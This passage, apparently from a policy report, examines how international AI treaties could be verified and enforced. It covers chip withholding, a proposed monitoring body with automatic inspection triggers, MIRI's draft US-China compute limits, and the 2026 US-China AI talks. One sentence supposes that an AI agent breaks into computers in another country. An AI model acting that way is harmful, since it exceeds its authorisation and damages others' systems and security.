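|---|---|---|
| Withhold new chips | Months to years | Chips already installed keep working |
| Withhold repairs and software | Weeks to months | A large operator can stock parts and train its own technicians |
| Cut connections | Hours, for a service with customers | Training needs little contact with the outside |
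| Suspend benefits of membership | Depends on the benefit | The benefit has to exist first |
| Trade sanctions | Months to years | They also hurt the states that impose them |
| Withdraw from the agreement | After any notice period | The cheat is free of the limits too |

Withholding chips looks like the strongest way to get compliance because so few companies can make them. Besides TSMC's share of production, Scher and colleagues point out that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and that two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory AI chips need. A state that lost access to all these suppliers would fall behind as its chips aged. But withholding chips would not stop a run in progress. If 1% of the example facility's 70,000 chips fail each year, it would lose only about 80 during the 41-day run.

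The threat of withholding chips is also weaker against China than it was, because the United States already restricts China's access to them. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the best chip China can buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers have ordered few because they are developing their own. On 16 November the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips abroad. Washington can hardly threaten to take away chips it already refuses to sell, so it would first have to offer China better access in return for compliance.

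There is no obvious state that could withhold chips from the United States. China's nearest equivalent is its supply of minerals. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Beijing had suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers, but only until late November. Each side could therefore hurt the other, but minerals and chips are both part of a trade dispute, and either government might use a treaty violation as a pretext for sanctions it wanted anyway. An independent finding by inspectors would make that harder.

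Other states could also refuse port repairs to a facility at sea, or the use of their ground stations to one in orbit. That would quickly hurt a company with customers, but a government that needed only one finished model could use its own port or ground station.

Withdrawal is the last resort, and it can come years after a violation. Washington publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that the 1987 treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019, which freed both sides from its limits. Withdrawing from an AI agreement would restart the race it was meant to prevent, so a cheat might expect the others to tolerate a lot of cheating before they withdrew.

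### A treaty organisation with automatic triggers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international organisation with three layers for a multilateral AI treaty. They would model its institutions on the OPCW, which works closely with industry, and its monitoring on the worldwide network of 337 facilities used to detect nuclear tests.

1. A Global AI Monitoring Network collects data continuously. Its sources are power grids, chip exports, patterns in the use of cloud services, and measurements that operators volunteer.
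2. Inspectors visit sites where the network has found something odd, where a member state requests it, or where the facility is large enough to need routine visits.
3. Unusual computing activity triggers a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another.

Suppose the example facility has declared that it only answers customers' questions. Its power use should rise and fall with their working day. If the power stays level around the clock while customer traffic drops, the chips are probably doing something else, and the organisation sends inspectors.

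The triggers for inspections would need careful calibration. If the organisation checked 210 sites of this size every week and 1% of the checks gave a false alarm, it would make about 109 unnecessary inspections a year. At the IAEA's rough cost of $50,000 per activity, these would cost only $5.5 million. Frequent false alarms might help, since a visit would no longer suggest guilt, but governments might also get used to ignoring the alarms.

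A bigger problem is that figures on power and cloud use come from the inspected state's own utilities and companies, which its government can order to lie. An underground nuclear explosion, by contrast, shakes instruments in other countries whether or not the testing state cooperates. Satellite images and foreign chip makers' sales records would be harder to falsify than the domestic figures.

The proposal came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave staffing, inspection triggers and terms of access for later work. They also warn that AI changes every 6 to 24 months, while the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely hold. Inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which is harder than checking for a banned substance. The design deals well with the reluctance to accuse, but it doesn't yet explain what would happen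 if the host refused to admit inspectors.

### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is much more detailed and far stricter. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

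An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. A technical body under the Council would coordinate inspections and keep the definitions up to date. The technical body's director could change the training limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

The limits depend on the number of operations. The last column uses Scher and colleagues' assumptions of 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation.

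| Training run | Rule | Time at the example facility | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring | Under 6 minutes | Under a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, approval and monitoring | 6 minutes to 10 hours | A week to 2 years |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | Over 10 hours | Over 2 years |

Training Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took about 40 times as many operations as the ban would allow. The draft also forbids using more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.

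A developer planning a run in the middle range would have to show the technical body all its code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and they could check that the run used only methods on an agreed list. The technical body could pause a run if the model began to show worrying abilities.

Random visits would be almost useless at these limits, since even 27 a year would have only a 3% chance of catching a ten-hour run. The draft therefore requires continuous monitoring in every covered facility. The rules apply to any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each government would have 120 days to find these groups and bring them into declared facilities. The draft also forbids splitting up chips to avoid the rules, since the world's 15 million H100-equivalents could otherwise be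 divided into more than 900,000 exempt groups of 16.

Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Members could generally buy AI chips, while suppliers would normally have to refuse countries outside the agreement. This would give governments a reason to join and something to lose if they cheated. For Taiwan, where TSMC is based, Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which it already accepts IAEA inspections without being a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

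The draft also bans or controls research on better training methods and more efficient chips. Otherwise the parties would have to keep lowering the limits until they covered ordinary computers, because the number of operations needed for a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to check that researchers comply.

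Enforcement starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If these fail, states could escalate to other ways of disrupting the forbidden project. Keeping the chips in known places would make them easier to disable.

The draft raises both the probability of detection (p) and the penalty (S) in the deterrence condition, the first through constant monitoring and the second through the threat of losing the chips. It needs to raise both because few treaties have asked states and companies to change their current practices so much.

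### Objections and replies

Scher and colleagues agree that neither government has the political will to sign, but expect leaders to act if they come to believe there is even a 10% chance of human extinction. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and tightening the rules in stages. Their argument is fair if one shares their estimate of the danger. But a government that considers the danger remote would mainly see the loss of a valuable technology, and small first steps would not change that.

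It is also unclear who would discipline the two leaders, the United States and China. They could put heavy pressure on a smaller state, but only they could put comparable pressure on each other. The Council approves challenge inspections by consensus, which appears to let either country block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues mainly answer that each would also run its own checks, with inspectors already inside the other's facilities. That should make cheating hard to hide. The response to cheating would still depend on reciprocity, since an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war.

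Existing chips could also let a state break out of the agreement quickly. A government that expelled the inspectors from the example facility could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 41 days, before most sanctions had much effect. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and their factories, which might lengthen a breakout to a decade or more, but they preferred to keep the benefits of existing AI and rely on monitoring and a firm response. The other parties could make use of the 41 days only if they had already agreed what to do on the first day.

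Critics also fear that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that risk but think the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They would limit abuse through narrow powers, multilateral control and transparency. Their argument is persuasive if superintelligence is near and controllable. If it is far off, people would be subject to surveillance now for an uncertain benefit.

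A different difficulty with automatic triggers is that a defence ministry may refuse to let an algorithm decide when foreign inspectors visit its computers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues answer that verification can't depend on a state's willingness to accuse another. As a compromise, the host could request a quick human review while inspectors travel to the site, and the visit would go ahead unless the reviewers agreed to cancel it.

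### The talks between the United States and China

The US and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI), as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the channel had no starting date, and that the governments had not said clearly which incidents it would cover or what they would tell each other.

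One likely use of the planned US-China incident channel would be to report an AI agent that had broken into computers in the other country. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments would first need to make their own companies report such incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one side tells the other. OpenAI's 83-day delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach suggests that getting companies to report would take some work.

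Both sides might keep to the incident channel without penalties, because it is a shallow agreement and neither wants to mistake an accident for an attack. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most that current relations allow.

Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself.

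TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would be monitored, and that they still have to decide what counts as a major operation. Chayes and Chayes would see this unclear wording as a likely source of compliance problems. Inspecting compute facilities would not help much, because the chips look the same whether or not an officer has approved an attack.

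Inspection does not appear in these accounts of the September and November agreements. Officials may have discussed it privately, but the announced agenda consists of talks about risk, warnings about accidents and advice on testing. Trump also opposed global rules that might hold AI back at the Shenzhen summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, which is much less than an offer to admit American inspectors.

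As of early December, the two leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Britain then takes over the G20 presidency, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to agree an AI safety pact at its summit in Manchester in November 2027. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, says that few people know what the pact would contain and that it would need American and Chinese approval.
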